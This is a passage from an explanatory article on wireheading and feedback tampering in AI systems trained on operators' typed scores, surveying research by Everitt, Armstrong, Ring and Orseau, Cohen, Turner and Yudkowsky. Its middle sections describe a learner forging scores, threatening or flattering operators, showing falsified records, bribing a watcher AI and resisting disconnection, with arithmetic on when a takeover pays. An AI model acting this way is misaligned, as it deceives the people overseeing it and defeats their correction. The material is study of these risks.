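# Wireheading and hijacking of the feedback channel in AI systems that learn from an operator's typed feedback

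## What is a typed feedback channel, and what counts as taking it over?

Many AI systems learn part of their behaviour from what people type to them. A user clicks a thumbs-down, picks the better of two answers or writes "shorter, please", and the company behind the system uses these reactions to adjust the system's later behaviour. Engineers rely on this feedback because nobody has written a formula for helpfulness, but most people can recognise a helpful answer. However, the system acts in the same world as the person, the keyboard and the file that holds the ratings, so its behaviour can change the ratings it learns from. Researchers call the extreme form of this, in which a system takes control of its own measure of success, wireheading.

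In the simplest case, one operator at a waterworks asks an AI system, the learner, for a daily one-page summary of fault reports. After reading each summary, the operator types a score from 0 to 10 and sometimes a sentence. The feedback channel is everything between the operator's judgement and the learner: the decision about what to type, the keystrokes, the stored record and the learner's reading of that record.

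### One message, followed from judgement to behaviour

On Monday, the learner's summary leaves out a leaking valve. The operator knows about the leak and thinks the summary is poor, though someone who hadn't heard of it would have thought the summary perfectly good. The operator then chooses how to word the feedback. "You left out the valve. List every open fault" conveys most of the judgement, while "not great" conveys very little. When typing the score, the operator may enter a 2 instead of a 3. A program writes the score and the sentence to a file, and may attach them to the wrong summary. The learner, or a separate program that prepares its training data, reads the file and has to interpret the sentence, for instance by deciding whether "every open fault" includes the ones left over from last week. The learner's behaviour then changes, and Tuesday's summary is longer.

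The operator then judges Tuesday's summary, so the chain is really a loop, and the learner acts at one point of it. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, put this into a formula. True feedback, D, is what the operator would say if informed and free of interference. Observed feedback, D̃, is what the learner records. The two are related by

$$\tilde D_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$$

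where K is the question put to the operator, S is the state of the world after the learner has acted (the operator's state of mind included), and c is a "corruption function". If the channel works perfectly, c returns D unchanged, and textbook reinforcement learning assumes exactly that. But the learner's actions change S, and S is an input to c.

Kumar and colleagues also built a simulated room in which this can happen physically. The reward, the number the learner is trained to maximize, is the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the learner can push the blocks. Moving one block falsifies the reward until the next update, while moving the other falsifies every later reading too. At the terminal, these would correspond respectively to changing Monday's 3 in the file and changing the program that writes the scores.

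Observed and true feedback can also differ when all the equipment works. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained a small language model each night on the day's attempts that had drawn a favourable reaction. In one set of runs, the simulated customers could see the conversation but not the database in which the work succeeded or failed. The program that interpreted their reactions did so correctly, but 80% of the attempts the model learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked it.

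### Three uses of what the operator types

The most direct way to use a score is as a reward to maximise. The learner tries things, and training strengthens whatever scored well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one example, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. For that update, the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alongside its existing signals.

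Comparisons feed a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a number r, so that the gap between two numbers predicts the choice. In the usual Bradley–Terry form, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

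so that a gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance. Finally they train the language model to produce answers with a high r, less a penalty for drifting far from the model they started with, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, set out in their survey. What the language model maximises is therefore a prediction of people's choices. Their actual choices sit one step further back, and any mistake in them, or in the fit, goes into the number.

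A sentence can also serve as evidence about what the operator was after. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants YES or NO. The model answers YES and adds a few words, and the user complains that they had said YES or NO only. The method then asks the same model how probable each word of its answer would have been had it seen the complaint beforehand. For the i-th word the training signal is

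$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where π is the probability the model gives to a word, x the conversation so far, o the complaint and y the answer. Words that become less likely in the light of the complaint get a negative value and training discourages them. No one types a score at all. After training on 14,000 real conversations, one model's win rate on a standard test of chat quality rose from 49.3 to 51.9. The gains may not travel far: *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that training on feedback found in chats helped on one benchmark and not on a harder one.

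Current assistants mix these uses. Ratings may go into training, along with the conversations being rated. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a Claude user clicks thumbs up or down, the company stores the entire conversation, including any custom styles and conversation preferences, and may train on it. The stored data therefore includes text that the model itself wrote. Before launching a new model, OpenAI tests it on a small number of users and looks at side-by-side comparisons. Corrections typed mid-conversation mostly take effect immediately, since the model can revise its answer after reading them, and companies typically discard them afterwards. Stored instructions, such as saved preferences and memories, change behaviour without any training. The assistant rereads them in each new conversation, so a sentence typed once keeps affecting its behaviour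 until someone deletes it.

Theorists distinguish reward maximisers, which choose actions for the reward they expect to receive, from value learners, which treat feedback as evidence about what they should aim for. This matters because a reward maximiser gives a forged score of 10 the same weight as an earned one, whereas a value learner need not. Today's language models don't fit neatly into either category.

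### Wireheading and its neighbours

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a bar to send a current through an electrode implanted in their brains. Rats in such experiments went without food and sleep. The word "wirehead" comes from Larry Niven's science fiction, beginning with the 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy*, and means a person addicted to current fed into the brain's pleasure centre. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) considered the analogy with machines precise for a learner whose own action raises its observed reward, and pointed out that systems without a reward signal have no exact counterpart.

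In AI, wireheading means raising the measure of success by interfering with the measurement instead of doing the thing it stands for. It is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not want. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) distinguishes wireheading from other reward hacking by whether the measurement works. When a learner pads its summaries because long ones score well, the scoring works as built but captures the aim poorly. It would be wireheading if the learner instead interfered with how the score is computed or observed.

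Feedback tampering is interference at the human end of the channel. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use the term for a learner that influences how people's feedback trains or updates its reward function (the program that computes its reward). They reserve "wireheading" for tampering with that program or its output, so they treat the two as separate kinds of tampering. Other writers also use "wireheading" for interference at the human end. For a typed channel, this broader use seems better because the person giving feedback is part of how reward is measured.

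Channel hijacking is any process, intended or not, by which the learner's own behaviour comes to determine the feedback in place of the operator's judgement. At the terminal the terms divide up like this:

| Link | What the learner does | Name |
|---|---|---|
| The summary itself | Pads the page because long summaries score well | Reward hacking, channel intact |
| Judgement | Flatters or misinforms the operator | Feedback tampering |
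| Choice of words | Threatens the operator, who thinks 3 and types 10 | Feedback tampering |
| Keystrokes | Types 10 on the operator's keyboard | Feedback tampering, by forgery |
| Stored record | Changes 3 to 10 in the file | Wireheading, even in the narrow sense |
| Learner's reading | Rewrites the rule that turns sentences into scores | Wireheading, even in the narrow sense |

Every row but the top one is channel hijacking, and so is the same effect when it comes about by chance.

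*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) sorts cases by the part that the system corrupts, which can be the reward signal, the reward function, the observations or the system's own beliefs. In an example of the last kind, a cleaning robot that is rewarded for believing the room is tidy finds where that belief is stored in memory and edits it. The learner in the bottom row, which decides for itself what "not great" means, is in a roughly similar position.

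### Armstrong's weather machine

Definitions based on links in the feedback chain assume that someone has already drawn the chain. In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), Stuart Armstrong looked for a definition that would work without a diagram, and tested candidates on an AI whose task is to increase air pressure. The AI might rewrite its internal reward counter, alter the wire leading into the counter, or threaten the people who decide what goes on the wire. It might also set every barometer in the world to read high, or build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air. Armstrong calls all of these clearly wireheading. He contrasts them with a case where the AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which really does raise the pressure. That is a terrible outcome and a failure of alignment, but it does not seem to be wireheading.

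He proposes distinguishing the cases by the size of what the agent manipulates. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards its implicit goal, it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" intended to measure that goal, so that the channel no longer measures it. A counter, a wire, a few officials and the air next to some barometers are all tiny compared with the atmosphere, while the carbon dioxide is on the same scale as the goal.

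Armstrong acknowledges that size comes in degrees. If the domes grow until they merge into one dome around the planet, a clear case of wireheading gradually becomes a clear case of something else. A commenter objected that no reasonably simple goal would lead a machine to build medium-sized domes, but even if that is true, it makes the ambiguous cases rare rather than impossible. Armstrong is also unsure about CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled endlessly through the same few targets and never finished the course. He thinks this probably isn't wireheading, because hitting targets is what the game is about. The same trick would look much more like wireheading in a game as rich as SimCity, where the score stands for the building of a whole city. Schools that teach to the test also fall outside the definition, except in extreme cases, because teachers drill pupils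 anyway.

Another commenter asked why wireheading should be separated from other reward hacking when both have the same fix, a measure that matches the real goal. Someone replied that the fixes might differ, and Africa and Ting firmly agree. The fix for padding is a better description of a good summary, but no description helps against a learner that can edit the score file, so the file has to be put out of its reach.

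### Hard cases at the terminal

Editing the stored score is the easy case to detect. The operator's judgement is still a 3 but the file shows a 10, so anyone who asks the operator will discover the mismatch.

A system that types on the operator's keyboard leaves less of a trace. The file matches the keystrokes exactly, and a check that compares what the program wrote with what it later reads back finds nothing wrong, even though the operator did not type them. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of the same type, in which a system that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer works out how to write an update for itself.

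Threats and flattery both distort feedback by influencing the operator. A threatened operator still thinks the summary is worth a 3 but types a different score, while a flattered operator may come to think it is worth a 10. *Alignment of Language Agents*, a 2021 paper on systems that act through text, classifies manipulating a person into giving more positive feedback as feedback tampering. It treats this as a particular concern for such systems because language is so effective at swaying judgement. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) prefer the term "feedback gaming" for the behaviour they studied, because their models exploited weaknesses that users already had. To them, "tampering" suggests a deeper and more lasting effect, such as a change in the user's values. They concede that the mathematics allows either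 description.

The GPT-4o update shows how hard flattery is to classify in practice. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had likely amplified the shift, along with other changes made at the same time. Nobody forged a rating, and as far as the company could tell, many of the people who tried the model before launch liked it. Whether their thumbs-up was true feedback depends on whether they would still have given it had they known that the model agreed with almost everyone, and some of them might have.

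Takeover is hard to define because the operator is both a measuring instrument and the person the learner serves. Armstrong remarks that what counts as wireheading depends on who is judging, because an AI whose makers care only about the score does nothing wrong by raising it in any way it can. The operator's mood is a narrow channel when the task is to summarise faults in a waterworks, where cheering the operator up is no substitute for finding the leak, but it is a large part of the goal when the task is to keep a lonely person company. Under Africa and Ting's formal test, an action is task-focused if it affects what the learner observes only through the state of the world, but someone still has to decide whether the operator's mood is part of that state or part of the instrument.

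Channel hijacking can occur even when every score is honest and accurately recorded. If a second operator, on the night shift, gives everything a 9, a learner that holds back its summaries until evening determines its scores by choosing who gives them. A gridworld described by Everitt and colleagues has the same structure. The agent starts with a reward function that wrongly rewards collecting rocks, and a user standing in its way will correct the function to reward diamonds. The agent can collect more reward by walking around the user. They define tampering by the conditions under which the designers expected the reward to be correct, one of which is that the agent does not avoid the user. For the waterworks, a condition might be that the day operator scores every summary. Writing down such conditions in advance settles many arguments about what counts as hijacking.

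Misreading an honest message becomes hijacking only if the learner's behaviour drifts towards whatever brings in the misread messages. The first of three programs that Kongsilp built to read users' reactions took "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own", a polite report of failure, for full praise, with a confidence above 0.9. That program was separate from the learner and frozen, so the learner could not change how it was judged, and the mistake was noise, a difference between what the person meant and what the system recorded. Drift is still possible, because a model trained on thanked failures learns to fail in ways that earn thanks. With the second version of the program, which also mistook polite surrender for success, three of five runs collapsed after the first night's training. Filtering out every suspicious thank-you would risk losing the sincere ones. The method of Kleine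 Buening and colleagues has no separate program for reading reactions. The same model interprets the complaint and is changed by it, so how it reads complaints can shift along with its behaviour.

### Deliberate and accidental capture

Suppose the learner fills in the score box with its own guess of 8, and the operator, who is in a hurry, usually just presses Enter. The learner is then in effect grading itself. It may have filled in the box only to save the operator time, or because it predicted that doing so would keep its scores high. The keystrokes and the file are the same in both cases. Capture is deliberate when the learner chooses the behaviour in order to control the feedback, and accidental when it has no such aim.

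Majha and colleagues mainly consider intentional cases, meaning those where exploiting the design is the rational choice for the system. Kumar and colleagues admit they have no principled way to tell a learner that actively tampers from one that merely fails to preserve the conditions its feedback depends on. They recommend measuring how much corruption occurs and how well the learner does its real task, and comparing both with a baseline design.

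An experimenter can sometimes learn more by removing the link between the behaviour and the reward. Africa and Ting had language models answer a question and then grade their own answer. In one condition the grade was the reward; in another the models graded themselves in the same way, but the grade did not affect the reward. On a summarising task, the average grade exceeded the actual accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 when it had no effect. More than half of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and the remaining 0.37 or so came from rewarding the grade.

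A learner may give high grades because it predicts that they bring reward, or because training strengthened the habit without any such prediction. The habit counts as accidental capture under the definition above, even though training selected it for its effect on the score. The two cases can be very hard to distinguish from the outside. Accidental capture is also hardest to avoid in the terminal setting. Kumar and colleagues expect it where the learner must handle parts of the feedback mechanism to do its job, such as in a task that requires talking to the supervisor. The learner in the waterworks meets this condition because it cannot deliver a summary without putting text in front of the person who scores it.

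## Why would a system trained to get high scores want control of the keyboard?

A learner can capture its feedback by accident, but deliberate capture requires a motive. The argument that a capable learner would have one goes roughly like this. The learner chooses its actions for the reward it expects. It works out that the reward depends on a number in a file, and on the operator's opinion only because the operator normally decides that number. It then finds a way to set the number itself, which yields more reward over the period it plans for than writing good summaries.

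In support of the middle of this argument, Everitt and colleagues point out that people can easily see how such exploits bring reward. They find no principled reason why an advanced learner designed to maximise reward couldn't see it too. The beginning and end of the argument are harder to establish, and most of the disagreement is about them.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the motive on its own by assuming away the difficulty of reaching the score file. They place a "delusion box" between the world and the agent. The box applies a function d to everything the world sends:

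$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

Here oᵉ is what the world sends, o is what the agent receives, and the agent chooses d again at every step. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. At the waterworks, the box would be a small program between the score file and the learner, and the learner could rewrite it at any time.

Ring and Orseau modelled their agents on AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable world consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. No computer could run AIXI, but the idealisation is useful because any failure must come from the agent's goal rather than a lack of intelligence.

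Take an agent whose payoff is a reward between 0 and 1. Let P be the probability it gives to the box being there, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Setting the box to output a constant 1 is worth at least P per step. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), on the generous supposition that in a world without a box, honest work would earn full marks. So the agent will use the box at the latest when

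$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns an average reward of 0.8, the agent has to be about 83% sure of the box before it switches. If honest work earns 0.2, 56% is enough. A higher average reward, r̄, delays the switch, but as long as r̄ is below 1, the agent will switch once it is confident enough.

Ring and Orseau considered three other kinds of agent. One pursues a goal defined by what it observes, so it has the box display the shortest series of observations that counts as success. Another aims to predict its inputs correctly, so it has the box produce something predictable. Only the third, which seeks knowledge, has reason to leave the box alone, because it can't learn anything new from a box it has programmed itself.

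They also compare the reward-driven agent with a drug user, but note that the agent doesn't lose its ability to reason or take in information, because it only needs to falsify one number. A learner that gives itself tens could still read the fault reports and the email in which the operator asks a technician to look at the score file.

### Two explanations of the same scores

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to believe in the box. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne tried to show why an advanced agent would form that belief. Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

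To rule out bad measurement, Cohen and colleagues imagine a magic box that truthfully displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the display, and a program passes the number to the agent as its reward. However much ordinary experience the agent has, two hypotheses fit it equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or the reward is the number the camera sees. Cohen calls these the distal (far) and proximal (near) models.

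At the waterworks, the corresponding hypotheses are that reward tracks the operator's judgement of how well the learner did its task, and that reward tracks the number in the file. Suppose the operator has typed a score on each of 200 days and the program has stored every one correctly. Both hypotheses predict the same 200 rewards, and more days of faithful scoring would not distinguish them. Their predictions differ only when the number in the file doesn't match the operator's judgement. The learner can test this by changing a stored 3 to a 10. Because its program reads the number in the file, it receives a reward of 10, which refutes the first hypothesis.

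An interviewer asks whether designers could teach the agent the difference by deliberately interfering with the number during training and marking those cases as not counting. Cohen replies that the agent can observe the mark too, so the hypothesis "the number in the file, unless the operator has marked it void" fits the data as well as the task hypothesis does. Each such exception makes the number hypothesis a little less simple, and Cohen allows that enough of them might lead an agent to disregard it, but he presents this as a research question.

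The whole argument rests on six assumptions, which come to this for a learner at a terminal:

1. The learner forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs a test when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the task hypothesis.
4. Testing the two hypotheses against each other is cheap.
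5. Some course of action open to it would secure lasting control of the reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in a contest it is possible to win.

Cohen gives exceptions to several of these assumptions. He has designed a pessimistic agent for which assumption 2 fails, though he doubts that anyone would build one by chance. Assumption 3 probably fails for a program that only plays chess. "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than "I am on a planet where a computer simulates chess and gives me reward when it records a win", so a chess program would have little reason to consider the longer explanation. The waterworks learner, however, already has to know about sensors, databases and staff to do its job, so the idea that its reward comes from one more database entry adds very little complexity.

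Whether Assumption 4 holds depends partly on how many scores the learner cares about. One altered score matters very little to a learner that will collect thousands, but a good deal to one that cares only about the next five. It also depends on who is watching, because an operator who notices the altered 3 may disconnect the machine. Assumptions 3 and 4 seem the most open to doubt, since ordinary engineering choices can make either of them false.

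Assumptions 5 and 6 sound extravagant, and Cohen has in mind a system that could take over the world. A learner with write access to an unchecked file could take control of its feedback with much less capability. Yet Cohen doubts that his argument applies to weaker systems, because a system that does anything visibly bad without full control gets switched off and so loses reward. If he is right, a reward maximiser that expects to fail at taking control will behave well, and its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do if it expected to succeed.

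### How many turns make a takeover worthwhile

Some arithmetic shows how the length of time matters. Count one summary and its score as a turn, and rescale scores to run from 0 to 1. Honest work earns 0.8 a turn for T turns. A takeover earns nothing for 5 turns while the learner prepares it. Then, with probability p, it succeeds and earns 1 a turn until the end; otherwise someone disconnects the learner and it earns nothing more. A reward maximiser prefers the takeover when

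$$p\,(T-5) > 0.8\,T$$

| Turns (T) | Honest work | Takeover, if it succeeds | Takeover pays when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 15 | never |
| 100 | 80 | 95 | p is above 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 995 | p is above about 0.80 |

With 25 turns or fewer, even a takeover that was certain to succeed would not make up for the 5 lost turns. Beyond that, a longer horizon makes the lost turns matter less, but most of this effect is reached by 100 turns. At any horizon, the learner will not attempt a takeover that has a 70% chance of success, because honest work scores too well and failure would leave it with nothing. With a harsh operator whose scores average 0.3, the threshold chance of success at 1,000 turns would be about 0.30.

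The penalty for failure matters even more. Suppose that a failed attempt merely sends the learner back to honest work for the remaining turns. The condition then becomes

$$p > \frac{20}{T-5}$$

so that at 100 turns a 21% chance of success is enough, and at 1,000 turns a 2% chance. Here the horizon makes an enormous difference. Small attempts that nobody would punish, such as altering a single score that could pass for a typing slip, are closer to this version of the example than to the first.

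Many learners have no fixed last turn. Their designers shrink future rewards by a constant factor γ for each turn of delay. In the original example, a takeover then increases the expected discounted reward when pγ⁵ is greater than 0.8. No value of p satisfies this at γ = 0.95. At γ = 0.99, p has to be above 0.84, the same as with 100 turns. Cohen told Hear This Idea that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't intervene in its reward, and designers have proposed short episodes as one remedy.

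### Idle or on guard

The example ends with the learner collecting scores of one. One view is that nothing more would happen, because a machine that can give itself full marks has no reason to do anything else. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach made this point jokingly as the "Lebowski theorem", in a tweet reprinted in *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*. He wrote that a superintelligent AI won't take on any job harder than "hacking its reward function".

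A LessWrong post, *The Lebowski Theorem*, sets out the serious version of the idea. Suppose a system gets reward for smiles, and someone fears that it will convert the solar system into tiny smiling faces. The system could get the same reward faster and with less risk by feeding pictures of smiles to its own cameras or raising the smile counter directly. Any catastrophic plan has an easier alternative that yields the same reward, so the system would presumably choose that instead.

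Eurisko, a program that Doug Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules and goals, is a precedent of sorts. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2013) retells how Lenat would leave it running overnight and often found in the morning that it had shut itself off. It had changed its rules to value making no errors as much as making discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. Yampolskiy reports that some people expect the same of any machine that understands itself well enough to change itself, and conclude that nobody would have reason to pay for one.

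This view mistakenly treats difficulty as a reason for the system to avoid a plan. A commenter on the LessWrong post asked whether we are assuming a lazy AI. People find effort unpleasant, but effort doesn't lower a learner's reward unless somebody subtracts it. The easy hack also has to last, and another commenter observed that a system which simply hacked its reward would be turned off within days. Cohen gave much the same answer when one of the podcast's interviewers suggested that a machine would find it easier to edit its own code than to take over the world. He said that editing the code brings maximal reward only while nobody undoes the edit, so the machine would have to deal with the people as well.

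The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose that the takeover has succeeded, that 995 turns remain, and that in each turn there is a probability q that someone notices the string of tens and disconnects the learner for good. Its expected reward is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{995}(1-q)^k$$

With q at 1%, this comes to about 99, compared with 800 from honest work over the whole period. A learner that seized the file and left q at 1% would therefore have done better to keep writing summaries. With q at 0.01%, the total is about 947, so almost everything the learner could gain by seizing the file depends on making q small.

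The easiest way to do that might be to show the operator a copy of the file with plausible scores in it. More thorough protection would mean controlling who can reach the machine, its power supply and its backups. Adding a second AI to watch the file may not help if it also maximises reward, because Cohen expects the first AI to offer it full reward for ignoring the tampering. There is also no obvious point at which the first AI would stop adding protection. Cohen says an agent that could raise its chance of a million years of full reward from 0.999999 to 0.9999999 would choose the actions that did so, and he gives defences against comets as an example.

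Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion more formally. They consider an agent whose code can be rewritten by the world, in a simple case where the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that makes the delusion box output zero for ever. An agent that has set its reward to 1 can then lose it only by being replaced, so the actions that maximise its reward are exactly those that preserve its code. It becomes indistinguishable from an agent whose only aim is to survive. The argument covers a special case of an idealised agent, but they think it carries over to real-world reward-driven agents under reasonable circumstances. Yampolskiy lists a grimmer form of the same idea, in which a system subdues or kills people because they are the main thing that could reduce its reward.

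Inertness is still a real possibility for a learner with a short horizon or no idea that anyone might switch it off. Eurisko seems to have been like that, as nothing in Lenat's account suggests that it planned for his return in the morning. The record of harmless cases is therefore not very reassuring about systems that do plan. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, but argue that pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe once the system is capable enough.

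### The wirehead fallacy

Everything so far concerns an agent that cares about its reward. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) denied that a mind has to care about its reward. He used the term "wirehead fallacy" for the claim that any indicator of success inevitably becomes a system's real goal, and he thought this claim combined several mistakes.

One mistake is to assume that a mind needs a separate pleasure mechanism to notice success, as humans do, when an ordinary thought would be enough. Another is that the claim leads to an infinite regress. If a mind confuses success with a counter that records success, it should also confuse the counter with its beliefs about the counter, and so on. The mistake he considered most subtle concerns planning. A planner chooses between futures by how well each fulfils its current goals. If it pictures a future in which its goal system has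 broken down and is flooding it with pleasure, it judges that future to be bad because its current goals go unfulfilled there, even though its future self would be delighted.

A learner at a waterworks might aim to ensure that the operator hears about every open fault. When it considers forging its scores, it foresees a file full of tens and a valve that is still leaking and unreported. That outcome is bad by its current aim, so it leaves the file alone.

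The reply is that this reasoning applies only to a planner whose present goal is about faults. A reward maximiser's present goal is the reward it will record, so it would rate the future with the file full of tens very highly. *The Lebowski Theorem* asks why such a system would care that it is reward hacking, even if it understood itself well enough to know.

Yudkowsky's point about planning also resolves his worry about the endless regress. A learner that judges futures by the number it will actually record gains nothing from a false belief about that number, so the regress stops there. Cohen uses the same reasoning when an interviewer asks whether an agent might delete its memories of low rewards. He replies that deleting them would not be a way to get more reward under any world model consistent with the agent's experience.

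Having a goal other than reward isn't enough for safety either. The goal-seeking agent in Ring and Orseau's paper had one and still used the delusion box, because its goal referred to observations. Yudkowsky's planner needs a goal that refers to the world itself. Hibbard proposed building agents with such goals, defined in terms of the agent's model of its environment. The model then has to be accurate, but he considered this a minor drawback, since an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a dangerous object for a harmless one.

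According to the LessWrong post, if designers could rely on a chess program to understand what winning "really" means and to refuse every way of cheating, then making AI safe should be easy too, because they could ask the program to avoid catastrophes and rely on it to understand what that really means. The post's reply on behalf of people who worry about AI is that designers would have many chances to get such a goal wrong, and a single failure could be disastrous. Yampolskiy, surveying the field twelve years after Yudkowsky, noted that many people expected advanced machines to choose not to wirehead, but he concluded that the problem remained unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain level of ability.

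### Does training by reward produce a system that seeks reward?

Yudkowsky's argument shows that wireheading isn't inevitable for minds in general, but not which kind of mind training on an operator's scores would produce. Alex Turner addressed that question in *Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay on his website, TurnTrout. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He argues that training by reward will not generally produce such a system.

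His case rests on what reward does during training, which is to make the computations that led to a rewarded action more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens the habits of recognising rubbish, picking it up and dropping it in the bin. Later, the robot learns that the button triggers the updates. Turner asks why it would then seize the button. Pressing it would train the robot to press it more in future, but nothing in the robot's history has given it a reason to want that. Similarly, a learner that earned its scores by finding faults may come to understand the score file fully and have no inclination to tamper with it.

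Textbook theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learner will end up with the policy that earns the most reward, which seems to contradict Turner. He replies that those guarantees hold only if the learner tries everything. If they applied to people, anyone would eventually cross the world to take cocaine because it is so rewarding. A real learner doesn't try everything, and if it has never edited its score file, training has never strengthened the habit of editing it.

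He gives a similar answer to the argument that training selects for high reward and must therefore select for systems that seek it. Evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce creatures that aim to do so. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If every high score at the waterworks went to a complete list of faults, training would favour a learner that aims at complete lists just as strongly as one that aims at high scores.

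Turner limits his claim to methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly, without giving it a model of the world that it can use to search for good plans. He concedes that AIXI would maximise reward and would kill its makers to do so. His objection therefore does not refute Ring and Orseau's conclusions, and the dispute is about whether real systems will resemble the agents they describe. Turner suspects the answer depends on how much of a system's thinking is a search through possible plans while it acts. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, the writer Gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

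In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen gives the example of a system that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to use the first few rounds of each game to find out what raises the score, and then do that. However it works internally, it must treat some observation as information about what it should be doing, and it can interfere with that observation. Cohen finds it implausible that a system could collect far more reward than any person, across new tasks, without trying to. He also thinks evolution is a poor guide to what training will produce, because evolution works slowly and responds only to what has actually happened. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training program with a model of the world can test a system's behaviour on situations that have never occurred.

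The video games show that a capable general system must pay attention to scores, but not quite that it would prefer a forged score to an earned one. A player can use the score to find out what a game is about and then care about the game, much as the waterworks learner might use the operator's scores to find out what a good summary is. It is a separate and difficult question whether a learner that treats feedback as evidence in this way still has a motive to tamper with it.

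Turner has since revised part of his argument in a follow-up on TurnTrout. In 2022 he had pictured a robot that starts training with no idea of what reward is, so there would be no early thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Language models, however, are exposed to text about reward before this kind of training begins, including the stereotype that clever AIs always try to get it, which they might come to apply to themselves. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously, and he cites an experiment in which a model altered its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He says he would be proved wrong by a published case of a system that, after standard training, pursues the reward signal over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and tries to influence the signal itself.

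Even if Turner is right about reward, a learner could still have a reason to take over the keyboard. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the argument, remarks in Turner's 2022 essay that an AI would probably want control of the reward button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. Suppose years of scores have produced a learner that aims to list every fault. A new manager wants only three lines a day, so the operator starts giving long summaries a 3. If those scores reach the training program, the learner will gradually turn into one that leaves faults out. Yudkowsky said a planner would judge a future by its present goal. By the learner's present goal, this future is bad, and the learner can prevent it by changing the 3s to 10s.

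## Does treating the operator's words as evidence remove the motive?

The learner changes the new manager's 3s to 10s because it is certain of its aim. If it were less certain, and treated each 3 as evidence that someone who knows what the summaries are for thought this one was poor, it would have no reason to forge a 10, just as a person who wants to know the temperature has no reason to hold a match to the thermometer.

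Treating the operator's words as evidence removes the motive to forge messages if the learner keeps track of which messages it caused and takes the operator's words to be about summaries rather than keystrokes. Even then, the learner may prefer some honest answers to others and arrange to get them.

### How much a typed sentence proves

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* gives the fullest early account. Yudkowsky describes programmers who type sentences such as "X is Friendly" to a young AI, where "Friendly" means roughly "good for people". The AI treats the sentence as sensory data, like a camera image. It believes that the programmers know something about Friendliness and that this knowledge affects what they type, so it treats their sentences as evidence. At the waterworks, X could be leaving repaired faults out of the summary, and the question would be whether that is what the operator needs.

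Yudkowsky imagines 100,000 possible worlds, all of which fit what the AI knows so far:

| | Programmer types "X is Friendly" | Types "X is unFriendly" | Types nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |

Before anyone types, the AI is 90% sure that X is Friendly. When it reads "X is Friendly", only the 72,100 worlds in that column remain possible, and X is Friendly in 72,000 of them, or 99.86%. The opposite message makes it 99.90% sure that X is unFriendly. If the programmer types nothing, the AI's confidence that X is Friendly rises to 95.24%, because these programmers are more likely to comment on bad ideas than on good ones.

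The same calculation is shorter in odds. For a message m,

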